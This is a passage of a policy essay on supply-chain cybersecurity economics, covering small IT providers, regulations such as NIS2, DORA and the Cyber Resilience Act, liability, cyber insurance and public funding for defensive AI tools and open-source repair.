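Kunreuther and Heal called for field studies in 2002. The best real-world evidence they cite concerns LoJack, a hidden device for tracking stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars have it, so it discourages theft in general, and owners who install it get less than 10% of the total benefit. This is good evidence that hidden protection can help other people, but it doesn't show whether companies with visibly good security divert attackers to their neighbours.

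A useful test would be to track how much an MSP's customers spend on their own protection after the MSP improves its security. An increase would support Kunreuther and Heal's account, while a decrease would be better explained by substitution.

### A small supplier with a critical customer

Suppose a breach at a thirty-person IT firm would cost the firm $100,000 and its hospital customer $2 million. An upgrade costing $40,000 a year would cut the chance of a breach from 20% to 5%. It would save the firm $15,000 a year on average and the hospital $300,000. The firm will turn it down, although the combined benefit is almost eight times the cost.

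The firm pays to repair its own systems, spends staff time on the repairs, and loses income from customers who leave. It doesn't bear the hospital's cancelled operations or the harm to patients who wait longer for treatment. The hospital's $2 million figure may leave out much of the harm to patients, so the hospital could undervalue the upgrade too.

A well-run firm that considers only its own losses may spend very little on security. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) extends an earlier result that the most profitable level of security spending is at most 37% of the expected loss. This limit applies if the firm cares only about average costs and no extra dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. The IT firm's own expected loss is $20,000 a year (20% of $100,000), so its limit would be about $7,400, however much the hospital stands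 to lose.

The hospital could pay for the upgrade and still be much better off. But it would first have to know that the firm is a danger, and it would have to be able to check that the firm had done the work. The firm's other customers would benefit without paying, and as in the total-effort case, the organisation with the most at stake may have to cover the whole cost.

If the firm stays vulnerable, the hospital may spend either more or less on its own security. Better firewalls become slightly less worthwhile, as in Kunreuther and Heal's model, because they do little against an intruder who comes in through the firm's trusted connection. Backups that the firm's technicians cannot reach become more valuable because they limit the damage from that intruder. The hospital may then have to spend heavily on backups and other safeguards because the firm did not make a $40,000 upgrade.

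Diversion might give the firm another reason to buy the upgrade, if attackers can see that it is well protected and choose another target. The firm and its hospital would both be safer, but patients as a whole would be no better off if the attackers chose another MSP that also serves a hospital.

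## Rules, liability and insurance for suppliers and service providers

The thirty-person IT firm turns down a $40,000 upgrade that would save its hospital customer $300,000 a year, because the firm itself would save only $15,000. The upgrade cuts the chance of a breach by 15 percentage points, so it pays for itself if a breach costs the firm about $267,000 (0.15 × $267,000 ≈ $40,000). A breach already costs the firm $100,000, so the upgrade would be worth buying if the firm also had to pay $167,000 of the hospital's $2 million loss, or only about 8%.

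Fines, lawsuits or higher insurance premiums could make it more expensive for a firm to go without the upgrade. A regulator could also require the upgrade.

### Which suppliers the rules cover

| Rules | Who they cover | A thirty-person supplier | Maximum penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 directive | Medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, including MSPs | Usually exempt | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | Applies through national laws, due in October 2024 |
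| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, medium and large MSPs, chosen critical suppliers | Exempt unless a regulator designates it | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Still in Parliament |
| EU: Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms and their most critical IT suppliers | Affected through its contracts | For critical suppliers, 1% of daily turnover per day for up to six months | Has applied since January 2025 |
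| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Covered if it makes such products | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | Reporting duties since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 |
| US: Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) | Defence contractors that handle sensitive information | Covered if it is such a contractor | Loss of eligibility for contracts | Phasing in until 2028 |

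NIS2 (*Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, EUR-Lex, 2022) treats managed service providers as a highly critical sector, alongside energy and health. It generally applies only to medium-sized and larger organisations, according to the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke. A firm counts as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and either its turnover or its balance sheet is no more than €10 million, according to Legiscope. EU countries can include a smaller provider if, for example, its failure could seriously affect public health, but they first have to know that a hospital depends on it.

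Providers that NIS2 covers must manage their own risks and those from their suppliers. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of a serious incident and report more fully within 72 hours. ENISA lists MSPs among the businesses that must also meet 13 groups of detailed technical requirements.

The British bill is similar. It would extend rules from 2018, which already cover hospitals, utilities and cloud services, to medium and large MSPs. The government's impact assessment, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (DSIT, 2025), estimates that the bill would cover 556 to 1,019 of the country's 12,867 MSPs, with a central estimate of 788, or about 6%. These firms would account for a much larger share of MSP revenue.

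Regulators could also designate a small firm as a critical supplier. DSIT expects them to designate between 56 and 130 suppliers to essential services, a range it extrapolated from two regulators' estimates. It has no estimate of how many small MSPs would be designated. Designation would suit a nine-person firm that runs a hospital's IT, if the regulator knew about it.

The definition of an MSP leaves a larger gap. According to the UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025), a company that sells software as a product is not an MSP, even if it sometimes installs patches remotely. The MSP rules would therefore probably not have covered SolarWinds when it sold Orion, unless a regulator had designated it.

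MSPs would also have to tell customers about incidents likely to have harmed them. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) says this duty begins after the provider submits its full report, which is due within 72 hours. In the ConnectWise attack, a notice three days later would have come too late to stop the burst of sign-ins, but it would have helped customers look for any access the attacker had left behind.

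Larger fines would matter only to the biggest providers. The current maximum is £17 million, which can be less than the cost of complying for many large organisations, according to the UK government's *Enforcement* (2025). The bill would raise the maximum to 4% of worldwide turnover for companies with a turnover above £425 million and leave it at £17 million for the rest.

None of this is law yet. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords will take the bill up again on 7 December. The MSP duties will then need further regulations, and ComplianceHub.Wiki does not expect them to take effect until around 2028. Ministers have kept adding to the bill. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports on amendments that would let ministers order MSPs and other companies to stop using a vendor on national security grounds.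 Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes another amendment, tabled in October, that is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen.

Until then, data protection law still covers small MSPs, because it has no size threshold. The ICO fined Advanced, the NHS software supplier, £3.07 million for inadequate security. Clifford Chance (2025) notes that this was the first penalty under the General Data Protection Regulation on a company that only processes data for others. The money went to the government rather than to the hospitals. The law protects personal data, so it helps less when a supplier's failure stops a service without exposing anyone's records.

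DORA comes closest to regulating suppliers by their reach. European financial supervisors designate IT suppliers as critical based on how much of the financial system relies on them and how hard they would be to replace. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The listed companies pay for their own supervision.

The supervisors have limited power over critical suppliers. They can fine a supplier for withholding information or refusing an inspection, but not simply for ignoring a recommendation to improve its security. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it. It seems very unlikely that an authority would order every bank to leave Amazon within a few months. Smaller suppliers are not on the list of critical suppliers, but banks that use them must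 keep a register of their IT contracts and insist on certain terms, such as rights to information and a way to end the contract.

### Product rules and purchasing power

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software such as remote management tools, so it fills some of the gap left by rules for service providers. It has no size threshold, so even a twelve-person company that sells installable software in the EU has to comply. From December 2027, products must have no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale, and makers must normally provide security updates for at least five years.

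The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. A maker has 24 hours to give a first warning after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. Small firms cannot be fined for missing that deadline, but they can be fined for breaking other parts of the act.

In its 2022 proposal, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost up to about €29 billion in total, or 2% of the affected market's turnover. It expected the proposal to reduce the cost of incidents to companies by €180–290 billion a year. The forecast savings depend on how many attacks better products would prevent, which nobody knew.

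The US Defense Department uses its purchasing power to enforce security requirements. Contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information have long had to meet 110 of them, but most could attest to their own compliance, and audits found that many had not met the requirements. Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, many of these contractors will need an outside assessor to confirm their compliance every three years. This phase is scheduled to start on 10 November 2026. A managed service provider that handles such information for a contractor does not need its own certificate, but the assessor examines its services as part of the contractor's assessment.

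The department put the cost of an outside assessment at about $105,000 over three years for a small organisation and $118,000 for a larger one. A workshop that earns $500,000 a year from defence work would spend about 7% of that income on assessment, while a company earning $50 million would spend less than 0.1%. The estimate leaves out the cost of the security itself, on the grounds that contractors should already have paid for it.

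### Exit and paperwork

Costs like these could lead small suppliers to give up regulated work. Experts quoted in ITPro's *British SMBs are glaringly unprotected* worried that the British bill would overburden small firms in public-sector supply chains. If small suppliers leave, their customers will probably move to larger ones. Those may have better security, but more customers would then depend on each of them.

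The costs in Britain would be considerable for a small firm. On DSIT's central figures, an MSP new to the rules would spend about £166,000 in the first year and £93,000 in each later year, excluding the cost of reporting incidents. The later annual cost is about 1% of turnover for a firm just above the €10 million line, and would be about 3% for one with a turnover of £3 million. DSIT has not estimated the cost to small firms that are designated, because later regulations will set their duties.

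These figures have a weak basis. The largest one-off item, £70,281 for physical security, is an inflation-adjusted figure from a survey of digital companies for a 2020 review. DSIT could not update it in 2022 because too few companies responded.

DSIT allows £92,635 a year for security staff and outside help, but only £519 for proving compliance. The £519 is based on 24 hours of staff time a year per company, which looks far too low for any firm that has to gather evidence for a regulator. If the true figure is much higher, either the total cost is higher too or companies will spend some of their security budget on paperwork.

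Regulated firms pay first, and they will also pay the regulator's costs. They could pass these costs on to customers, although 93% of organisations under the 2018 rules told a government review that they had not raised their prices. That group includes NHS trusts, which do not charge most patients, so the figure is a poor guide to what MSPs will do.

### Have rules reduced attacks?

DSIT calculates that the new duties for MSPs and data centres would pay for themselves if they prevented 109 attacks a year, at an average cost of £1.1 million each. That is about one attack a year for every eight of the 852 firms. This is a demanding target, but the calculation includes only the attacked company's own losses. One attack cost Synnovis an estimated £32.7 million, as much as 30 average attacks, excluding the harm to patients. The attack led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures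 and contributed to a patient's death, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*.

It is unknown whether the duties would prevent that many attacks. DSIT says there is not enough evidence that the 2018 rules reduced incidents. The government mostly measured effort. For example, 71% of essential service operators reported that their boards gave cyber security more support.

Incident reports do not show much about whether the rules work either. Operators reported only 13 incidents in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021, because the rules did not require a report unless an attack had seriously disrupted a service. The bill widens the definition of a reportable incident, so the number of reports will probably rise even if the rules work.

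There is some evidence on whether other measures work. The British government says that organisations with its Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers five basic controls, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Firms that volunteer for a certificate are probably more careful anyway, so the certificate may explain only part of the difference. American states passed data breach notification laws at different times, which allowed Sasha Romanosky and two colleagues to make a better comparison in 2011. They found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. The effect is modest and concerns stolen personal data rather than attacks that spread through suppliers.

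NIS2, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act are too new for similar studies, and counting CMMC certificates would measure only compliance. But researchers could use the size thresholds to test whether the rules reduce attacks. An MSP with 45 staff is much like one with 55, so if attacks on the larger firms declined after the rules took effect and attacks on the smaller ones did not, the rules would be the likely reason. The exempt firms do not have to report incidents, so researchers would need data from insurers or security companies.

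### Why harmed customers seldom recover their losses

Surnow notes that lawsuits usually target the company that suffered the attack. Several public authorities sued Change Healthcare for failing to protect consumers' data. The United States has no clear legal precedent for holding a software supplier liable when the supplier is at fault.

The first obstacle to recovering losses from a supplier is often the customer's own contract. Suppliers commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses such as cancelled work. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over the 2024 outage, which Delta said had cost it $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers had said that the contract capped the company's liability at a few million dollars. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia let much of the case go ahead, including a claim of gross negligence. Liability caps often do not apply to gross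 negligence, but few small businesses could afford to argue that in court.

Suppose the hospital pays the IT firm $60,000 a year and the contract caps damages at one year's fees. A breach then costs the firm at most $160,000, and the upgrade saves it $24,000 a year, which is still less than the upgrade's $40,000 cost. Raising the cap to three years' fees would make the upgrade worthwhile for the firm, since it would save $42,000. That assumes the hospital always wins. If it could prove fault only half the time, the cap would have to be about twice as high.

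Indirect customers usually have no contract to sue under. Coop, for example, closed shops because its till supplier used Kaseya's software. Courts in England and the United States are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between companies that never dealt with each other. The customer also has to show that the supplier was careless and that this caused the loss, which is difficult when the supplier kept few records.

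Even if a customer wins its claim, the supplier may be unable to pay. A firm that would go bankrupt after paying $200,000 has no financial reason to care whether a breach would cost its customers $2 million or $20 million. Higher liability therefore changes the behaviour of large suppliers more than that of small ones.

The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product, so software makers will be liable for some kinds of harm caused by products sold from 9 December 2026. Claimants will have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damaged property or lost personal data. A patient injured because of defective software might get compensation, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of cancelled operations.

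#### The case against SolarWinds

In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown. It accused them of misleading investors about the company's security before and after the Russian intrusion. In July 2024, a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about what SolarWinds had said after the attack. The judge also rejected the SEC's argument that rules on internal accounting controls covered cyber security in general.

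The surviving claim alleged that SolarWinds had committed fraud in a website statement describing its security practices. The SEC dropped the claim in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

Even if the SEC had won its case against SolarWinds, it would have done little for the agencies and companies that the spies broke into. Disclosure law protects people who buy shares, and SolarWinds had already agreed to pay $26 million to settle a claim by its shareholders. A supplier with poor security can comply with the law by describing that security honestly. The law also does little about weak security at a privately owned IT firm with thirty staff, because the firm has no public investors.

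### What insurers reward and what they exclude

Insurance can turn a rare, large loss into a yearly premium that depends on how well a firm protects itself. Insurers commonly ask about two-factor login and backups, and may refuse to cover a firm that lacks them.

The size of the discount depends on whose losses the policy covers. If it covers only the IT firm's own loss, the upgrade justifies a discount of at most $15,000 a year, which will not persuade the firm to spend $40,000. If the policy also pays the hospital up to $500,000, the upgrade reduces expected claims by another $75,000, which would justify its cost. But the firm has little reason to buy that cover if the hospital cannot sue it successfully. The hospital could make the cover a condition of the contract, which would also ensure there was money to pay a claim.

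Insurers often rely on what firms tell them about their security. In 2022, Travelers went to court to cancel a policy after a ransomware attack on International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, because the company had wrongly said that it used two-factor login throughout. The company agreed to the cancellation. Cancelling cover after an attack may encourage other firms to answer more carefully, but it leaves less money to cover the losses of the victim and its customers.

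Attacks that hit many firms at once are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in an average year and rarely more than $20 million. Now suppose all the firms use the same software, and a flaw in it hits every one of them in one year out of 100. The yearly average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays $1 billion in the bad year. If investors want 5% a year for keeping $1 billion available, the premium has to rise from about $10,000 per firm to about $60,000.

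Many firms would not pay what it costs to insure the largest events, so insurers limit or exclude them. Merck's insurers refused to pay for the damage from the NotPetya attack, citing exclusions for war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023, finding that the exclusions did not cover an attack on a civilian company's computers, and the remaining parties settled in January 2024. By then, Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to use clearer wording, and since March 2023 their standalone cyber policies have had to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. That exclusion might apply to an attack on the payment system, but probably not to the attack on ConnectWise's customers, even though Microsoft linked it to China.

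A government backstop would cover part of the losses beyond what private insurers can bear. The United States has one for terrorism, which pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible. It can cover cyber attacks, but only those the Treasury certifies as terrorism, so it would not cover ordinary ransomware or a faulty update such as CrowdStrike's. Britain's equivalent, Pool Re, covers physical damage from cyber terrorism.

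In 2022, the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the Treasury and CISA assess whether catastrophic cyber attacks called for a federal insurance response, and the Treasury asked for public comments. By the end of 2025, neither the United States nor Britain had created a general government backstop for cyber insurance. The US terrorism insurance programme expires at the end of 2027, so Congress will have to decide whether to renew it, and could also widen it to cover more cyber losses.

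A government backstop could make insurance cheaper and spare governments from having to improvise aid, as Britain did when it guaranteed a loan to Jaguar Land Rover. It could also weaken firms' incentive to protect themselves if insurers stopped worrying about which firms shared a supplier. The government could reduce that risk by charging insurers for the guarantee, and charging more for policies whose holders rely heavily on the same few suppliers. Uninsured firms would get nothing directly, and a dental practice that cannot afford a policy now would benefit only if the backstop lowered premiums a lot.

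## Whether public money should pay for defensive AI

The thirty-person IT firm would buy the $40,000 security upgrade if someone else paid just over $25,000 of the price. A government that paid this share could save the hospital far more than the government spent. But it would waste the money if the hospital was about to pay, or if a new rule was about to make the firm buy the upgrade.

How much a government should contribute also depends on what it is buying. Defensive AI can mean a patch that anyone can use, a monitoring contract for one firm, or the computing power and expert time that both require.

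### What the money would buy

A published fix to shared code is close to a public good. Suppose a fix to a free logging component costs $20,000 to write and saves each of 10,000 organisations $20. The fix would be worth $200,000 in total, but no organisation would pay more than $20 for it, and all of them could use it without paying. A government can reasonably pay the whole cost, unless a company with a lot at stake would have written the fix anyway.

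Monitoring mostly benefits the firm that buys it. Suppose it costs a clinic $10,000 a year, saves the clinic $8,000 and saves organisations connected to the clinic $5,000. The total saving of $13,000 makes it worth buying, but the clinic won't buy it without help. The subsidy has to cover at least

cost − the firm's own saving

which is $2,000 here, or 20% of the price. For the IT firm's upgrade it is 63%. A clinic that would save $11,000 by itself needs no subsidy. Nor is there an externality to correct at a dental practice whose breaches harm nobody else, however poor its security, although a government might want to help it for other reasons.

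Computing power and expert time used to protect a dental practice can't also be used to protect a hospital. Cloud companies can add computing power fairly quickly, but training a security specialist takes years. If specialists are already fully booked, a subsidy will mostly raise their fees and move them from one customer to another. Murphy and Stone expect a severe shortage if attacks rise sharply, and suggest combining subsidies with tuition credits or tax relief for training.

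Whether public money should pay for computing and experts depends on what they produce. A government could, for example, pay for the computing used to scan shared code and leave companies to pay for scanning their own products.

### The case for subsidy

Suppose 200 banks use the same payment software and one of them finds a flaw in it. The bank can protect itself by changing its own settings. Confirming the flaw and reporting it to the maker takes more staff time, and most of the benefit goes to the other 199 banks, so the bank might keep quiet or never look for flaws at all. Aldasoro and colleagues consider this a direct reason for coordinated scanning and information-sharing, which is a narrower claim than saying governments should subsidise every firm's security tools.

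Outside researchers also have less reason to report flaws than they used to. Many companies pay "bug bounties" to people who find flaws in their software, but Aldasoro and colleagues note that most such programmes are cutting payments now that AI can find flaws. According to IAPS, someone who finds a critical flaw in open-source software can often earn more by selling it to a broker, a criminal or a government than by telling the maintainers.

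Public money may now be needed more for fixing flaws than for finding them. In August 2025, Murphy and Stone argued that the speed of writing fixes was not what kept most systems insecure. They cited Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws and said that software makers fixed 96.9% of its findings before its deadline for publishing them. But since then, some volunteer maintainers have struggled to keep up with the reports from Anthropic's scan, and paying for more discovery could add to their backlog.

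Murphy and Stone want governments to subsidise security audits for firms without security staff, or to carry out the audits themselves. They also suggest public investment in technology that helps software suppliers patch their customers' systems faster. They propose letting consumers sue companies that lose their data through unreasonably poor security, but accept that small firms may not respond to that threat or even know about it.

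IAPS concentrates on shared software and public services. It wants the US National Science Foundation to pay research institutions to find and fix flaws in open-source code. It also proposes bounties modelled on Germany's Sovereign Tech Resilience programme, which pays maintainers for fixing flaws as well as researchers for finding them. For poorly funded infrastructure operators, IAPS recommends both a federal pilot of automated security testing and larger state and local grants focused on fixing known flaws.

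### Four ways to spend the money

| Design | Who qualifies | What the programme delivers | Who installs the fix | How to measure success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source repair | Projects whose code is in many critical systems | Tested patches and paid time for maintainers | Software makers, then their customers | Share of affected systems running the fixed version after 30 days |
| Vouchers | Small firms, ideally those with critical customers | Part of the price of an audit, monitoring or repairs | The firm or its MSP | Breaches at firms that won a voucher in a lottery, compared with those that lost |
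| Payments to MSPs | MSPs with many customers or critical ones | Money to isolate customers from one another | The MSP | Number of customers a hired tester can reach from one customer's computer or one technician's account |
| National scanning | Any organisation with systems on the internet | Regular scans and warnings | The organisation or its MSP | Time to repair, compared with similar organisations that got no warning |

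#### Repairing open-source code

An agency would rank open-source projects by how many critical systems use them. AI tools would scan the highest-ranked ones, and a reviewer would confirm each flaw. The agency would then pay the maintainer to check and release a fix. After that, every company that builds the code into a product would have to update the product, and every customer would have to install the update.

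These last steps can take much longer than the repair. Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014, let attackers steal sensitive data from servers that used OpenSSL, a free encryption library. The fix was simple, but Murphy and Stone point out that owners of industrial controllers and network equipment containing OpenSSL had to wait weeks for the makers to update their products. Owners whose maker had gone out of business never got an update.

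The best evidence on AI repair comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the competition, explains that teams built systems to find and patch flaws in real open-source C and Java projects without human help. DARPA (2024) promised $29.5 million in prizes and required teams to release their systems to the public.

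The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge planted 63 flaws for the final. Together, the seven teams' systems found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems had found 37% and patched 25%. In the final they also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, which is better evidence that they work on ordinary software. The teams produced 11 patches for these flaws, all in Java code.

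DARPA put the average cost at $152 per successful task, but demonstrating that a flaw existed counted as a success even without a patch. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists total computing costs of $359,000. That is about $6,600 for each of the 54 patches, of which 43 were for planted flaws and 11 for real ones. This figure excludes the prizes, the teams' salaries and any installation costs.

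DARPA then set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. Attackers exploited about 1% of the flaws published in 2025, according to IAPS. At that rate, the government would pay about $1 million for each flaw that attackers would have exploited. That looks cheap for a component as common as OpenSSL but expensive for a program that few important organisations run.

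The finalists have found it harder to work with infrastructure operators. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five. Some operators didn't understand how the system would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits, which came second, had more success in a project with the US health department that fixed many flaws in medical devices.

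Most public support specifically for defensive AI still appears to go to research. ARPA-H, the US health research agency that worked with DARPA on the competition, announced the UPGRADE programme in 2024. It offers more than $50 million to develop tools meant to find flaws in hospital equipment and help staff test and install patches, the stage at which most other programmes stop.

#### Vouchers for small firms

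A small firm would apply for a voucher, choose an approved supplier and pay the rest of the bill. If size were the only condition, much of the money would go to firms like the dental practice. Asking applicants to name a hospital, utility or bank that depends on them would direct more of it to firms whose breaches harm others. The voucher should also cover repairs, because a firm without security staff can do little with an audit report.

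The largest comparable American programme does not give grants to private companies. The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program provided $1 billion over four years under a 2021 law, according to the National Association of Counties. HigherGov, which lists government funding, says that under the 2025 terms only states and territories could apply, and they could pass money on to local governments but not to companies or non-profits. A private managed service provider that served a county hospital could not get a grant, although the county could use one to hire a contractor.

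By August 2024, the programme had awarded about $172 million for 839 projects, or roughly $205,000 each, according to GAO. The projects included new equipment, two-factor login and written security policies. GAO checked whether the agencies had followed the law when awarding grants, but it did not measure whether the projects prevented attacks. Government Technology reported that one official told Congress the results had been "extremely positive", but state and local officials were asking for more money at the time.

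Congress let the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program lapse at the end of September 2025. It then restored the programme's legal authority until 30 January 2026 but provided no money for new grants (StateTech, 2025). Quinlan reported in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (2026) that Congress had still not renewed the programme by September 2026, and that state and local groups had asked for $300 million for one year. The House had passed a bill to extend it until 2033, but the Senate had not acted on the bill. The bill would also have GAO review how a sample of grant recipients adopted AI (Western Water, *Cybersecurity grants for states and tribes move through Congress*, 2025).

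The programme's prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Bennie Thompson, who is likely to chair the House Homeland Security Committee, promised to make an extension a priority (Starks, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, 2026). State technology leaders now cite AI-powered attacks as a reason to renew the programme (StateTech, *States to Congress*, 2026).

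Britain has tried something closer to a voucher. In 2023, the NCSC began offering small charities and legal aid firms about 20 hours of free expert help towards a Cyber Essentials certificate. The government's figure of 92% fewer insurance claims covers certificate holders in general, so it is weak evidence of this help's effect. The gap could also arise because careful firms are more likely to get certified. Suppose careful firms have a 1% yearly chance of a claim, careless firms have a 15% chance, and only careful firms get certificates. Certificate holders would then make 93% fewer claims than careless firms even if the certificate had no effect.

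A government with more applicants than vouchers could avoid this problem by choosing the recipients at random. The British innovation foundation Nesta did this around 2010 with £4,000 vouchers that small firms in the Manchester area could spend on services such as design. Winners started more projects than losers and had faster sales growth at first, but the advantage disappeared within a year. A similar test of security vouchers would need many firms, because breaches are rare, and should follow them for several years.

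#### Paying providers to isolate their customers

A government would first ask hospitals, utilities and banks which MSPs they use. It would offer those MSPs money to divide their customers into groups with separate administrator accounts, and to have technicians connect from isolated machines. A hired tester would then try to get from one customer's systems into others'. The MSP could receive half the money after passing the test and the rest after passing again a year later, to give it a reason to keep the groups separate.

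Dividing the example MSP's 201 customers into ten groups would spare about 3.6 of them from a breach each year on average. If a breach costs each customer $50,000, that saves about $180,000 a year. A one-off payment of $60,000 would be good value even if the true benefit were half as large, provided technicians didn't hold logins for every group.

Isolated machines for technicians are a less certain investment because they do little for the hospital unless breaches at small customers often spread to the provider. A government could pay for the separate accounts first and collect data on how often breaches spread this way before paying for the machines.

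Subsidizing the MSP can also cost much less than subsidizing its customers. In the tipping example, one subsidy to the MSP made protection worthwhile for every customer. But this design seems to be untested, and that result comes from a model in which everyone knows the risks.

#### Free scanning

CISA already offers a free scanning service. An organisation signs an agreement and gives CISA a list of internet addresses. CISA scans them and sends a weekly report with recommended repairs. According to a CISA fact sheet, it scans again after 12 hours if it found a critical flaw, after 24 hours if it found a high-risk one, and after up to a week if it found nothing. The organisation has to make the repairs itself.

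The published results are modest. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals* examined nearly 3,500 organisations that had signed up for its scans before April 2022. Security Boulevard's *CISA Cites Modest Progress in Reducing CVEs* (2023) reports that their average number of flaws known to be under attack fell by almost 20%. The number of risky services they left open to the internet, such as remote desktop access, fell by 1% or less. CISA tracked the same organisations throughout, so new members could not change the average. But organisations that ask for a scan probably care more about security than most, and CISA did not compare them with similar ones that hadn't joined.

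An experiment after Heartbleed provides better evidence. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet for servers that still had the flaw and warned their operators in two randomly chosen batches. Before the second batch was warned, about 39.5% of the first had installed the fix, compared with 26.8% of the second. The warnings therefore helped, but most warned operators still hadn't installed the fix after about a week.

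Scanning from outside misses many routes into a supplier. It might have found some of the unpatched N-central servers in August 2026, but not the stolen ConnectWise credential in October. It also depends on small firms asking for it, though the NCSC has scanned internet-connected systems across Britain without waiting for requests since 2022. The harder task is then to work out which firm owns an internet address and find someone there who will act.

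The United States has been cutting other free help. In September 2026, CISA ended six assessments that its regional staff carried out for infrastructure operators, Cybersecurity Dive reported. One of them examined how well an organisation managed its dependence on suppliers. CISA said it wanted to reduce duplication and would direct organisations to its published security goals instead, according to *CISA Scraps 6 Free Cybersecurity Assessments for Critical Infrastructure Operators* from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. Those goals are a poor substitute for an assessment at organisations where nobody knows how to meet them.

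The government has also cut part of its funding for a centre that gave free monitoring and advice to 18,000 state and local bodies, hospitals and utilities. States can now use their federal grants to pay for the centre's services, according to CIS's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, but Congress has not funded new grants.

### Who ends up paying

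Public money can cover costs that companies ought to bear. If a government repairs a commercial remote management tool, the maker saves money and has less reason to write better code next time. Volunteers who maintain open-source code have no profits to protect, but large companies sell products that contain this code. IAPS describes big technology companies' contributions to open-source security as relatively small. A government could pay only for code that has no commercial owner and ask the biggest users to match its contribution. Those companies would still benefit, as would the hospitals and clinics that use their products.

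Grants can also pay for things that firms were going to buy anyway. Suppose a voucher covers half the price of a $10,000 service and 100 firms use one. If 60 of them would have bought the service without help, the government spends $500,000 to get 40 extra purchases, or $12,500 for each. It would have spent less by finding those 40 firms and paying the full $10,000 for each. Public money might also displace donations such as the credits that Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing participants.

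Making recipients pay a share does not fully keep public money from going to firms that had already budgeted for the service, because those firms can pay most easily. StateScoop reports that the American grant programme requires a contribution that grows each year. The requirement discourages projects that nobody really wants, but it may also exclude the poorest towns.

Payments for isolating customers are less likely to replace private spending, because a tester can first check whether the MSP has already done the work. But they reward MSPs that neglected it, and others might delay in the hope of being paid. Announcing a cut-off date after which a rule requires the work would give MSPs a reason to act sooner.

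### Staff, shared tools and misuse

A free AI tool is of little use to a firm with nobody to run it. Aldasoro and colleagues cite research in which firms were most resilient to cyber risk when they both used AI tools and developed AI themselves, which a thirty-person firm is unlikely to do. Some tools are also harder to run than others. Murphy and Stone note that AI code review works much the same way everywhere, because most software uses a few languages and frameworks. Network monitoring tools have to fit each company's systems and can be expensive to run continuously.

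Governments could pay for finished work, such as a patched server, instead of a software licence. A managed service provider (MSP) could do that work for many customers. IAPS also suggests updating "circuit rider" programmes, in which technicians travel between small utilities, to help those utilities automate their defences. Both ideas still need skilled people, but a good AI tool might let each technician serve more organisations.

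Giving everyone the same tool creates a different danger. If a government provided 10,000 clinics with one monitoring program that had administrator access, a faulty update could stop them all, as CrowdStrike's update did to its customers. Offering several approved tools, limiting their permissions and releasing updates in stages would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the tools might rely on the same AI model or cloud company. Outside scanning is safer in this respect, since a clinic can keep working if the scanner fails. But the scanning agency would hold a list of unpatched systems across the country, which attackers would want to obtain.

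Attackers can also use publicly funded tools, including the systems that all seven finalists in DARPA's competition agreed to release for download. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told Cybersecurity Dive that such tools could help attackers who get access to the same data. The extra danger is probably small, because attackers already have ARTEX and cheap AI models. Companies can also run the tools on private code that attackers cannot see.

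Publishing fixes seems the more serious risk, because a successful repair programme could temporarily increase the danger to firms that patch slowly. An agency that funded both repair and scanning could prepare a test for each flaw before the patch came out, then begin warning exposed organisations immediately.

### When to pay and when to make a rule

A rule costs taxpayers less than a subsidy because the supplier pays for the work. But it requires a regulator that can identify the supplier and check its work, and a supplier that can afford to comply.

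| Design | Better than no action if | Better than a rule if |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source repair | No company would fix the code anyway, and users install the patches | Volunteers maintain the code and could stop work if a rule burdened them |
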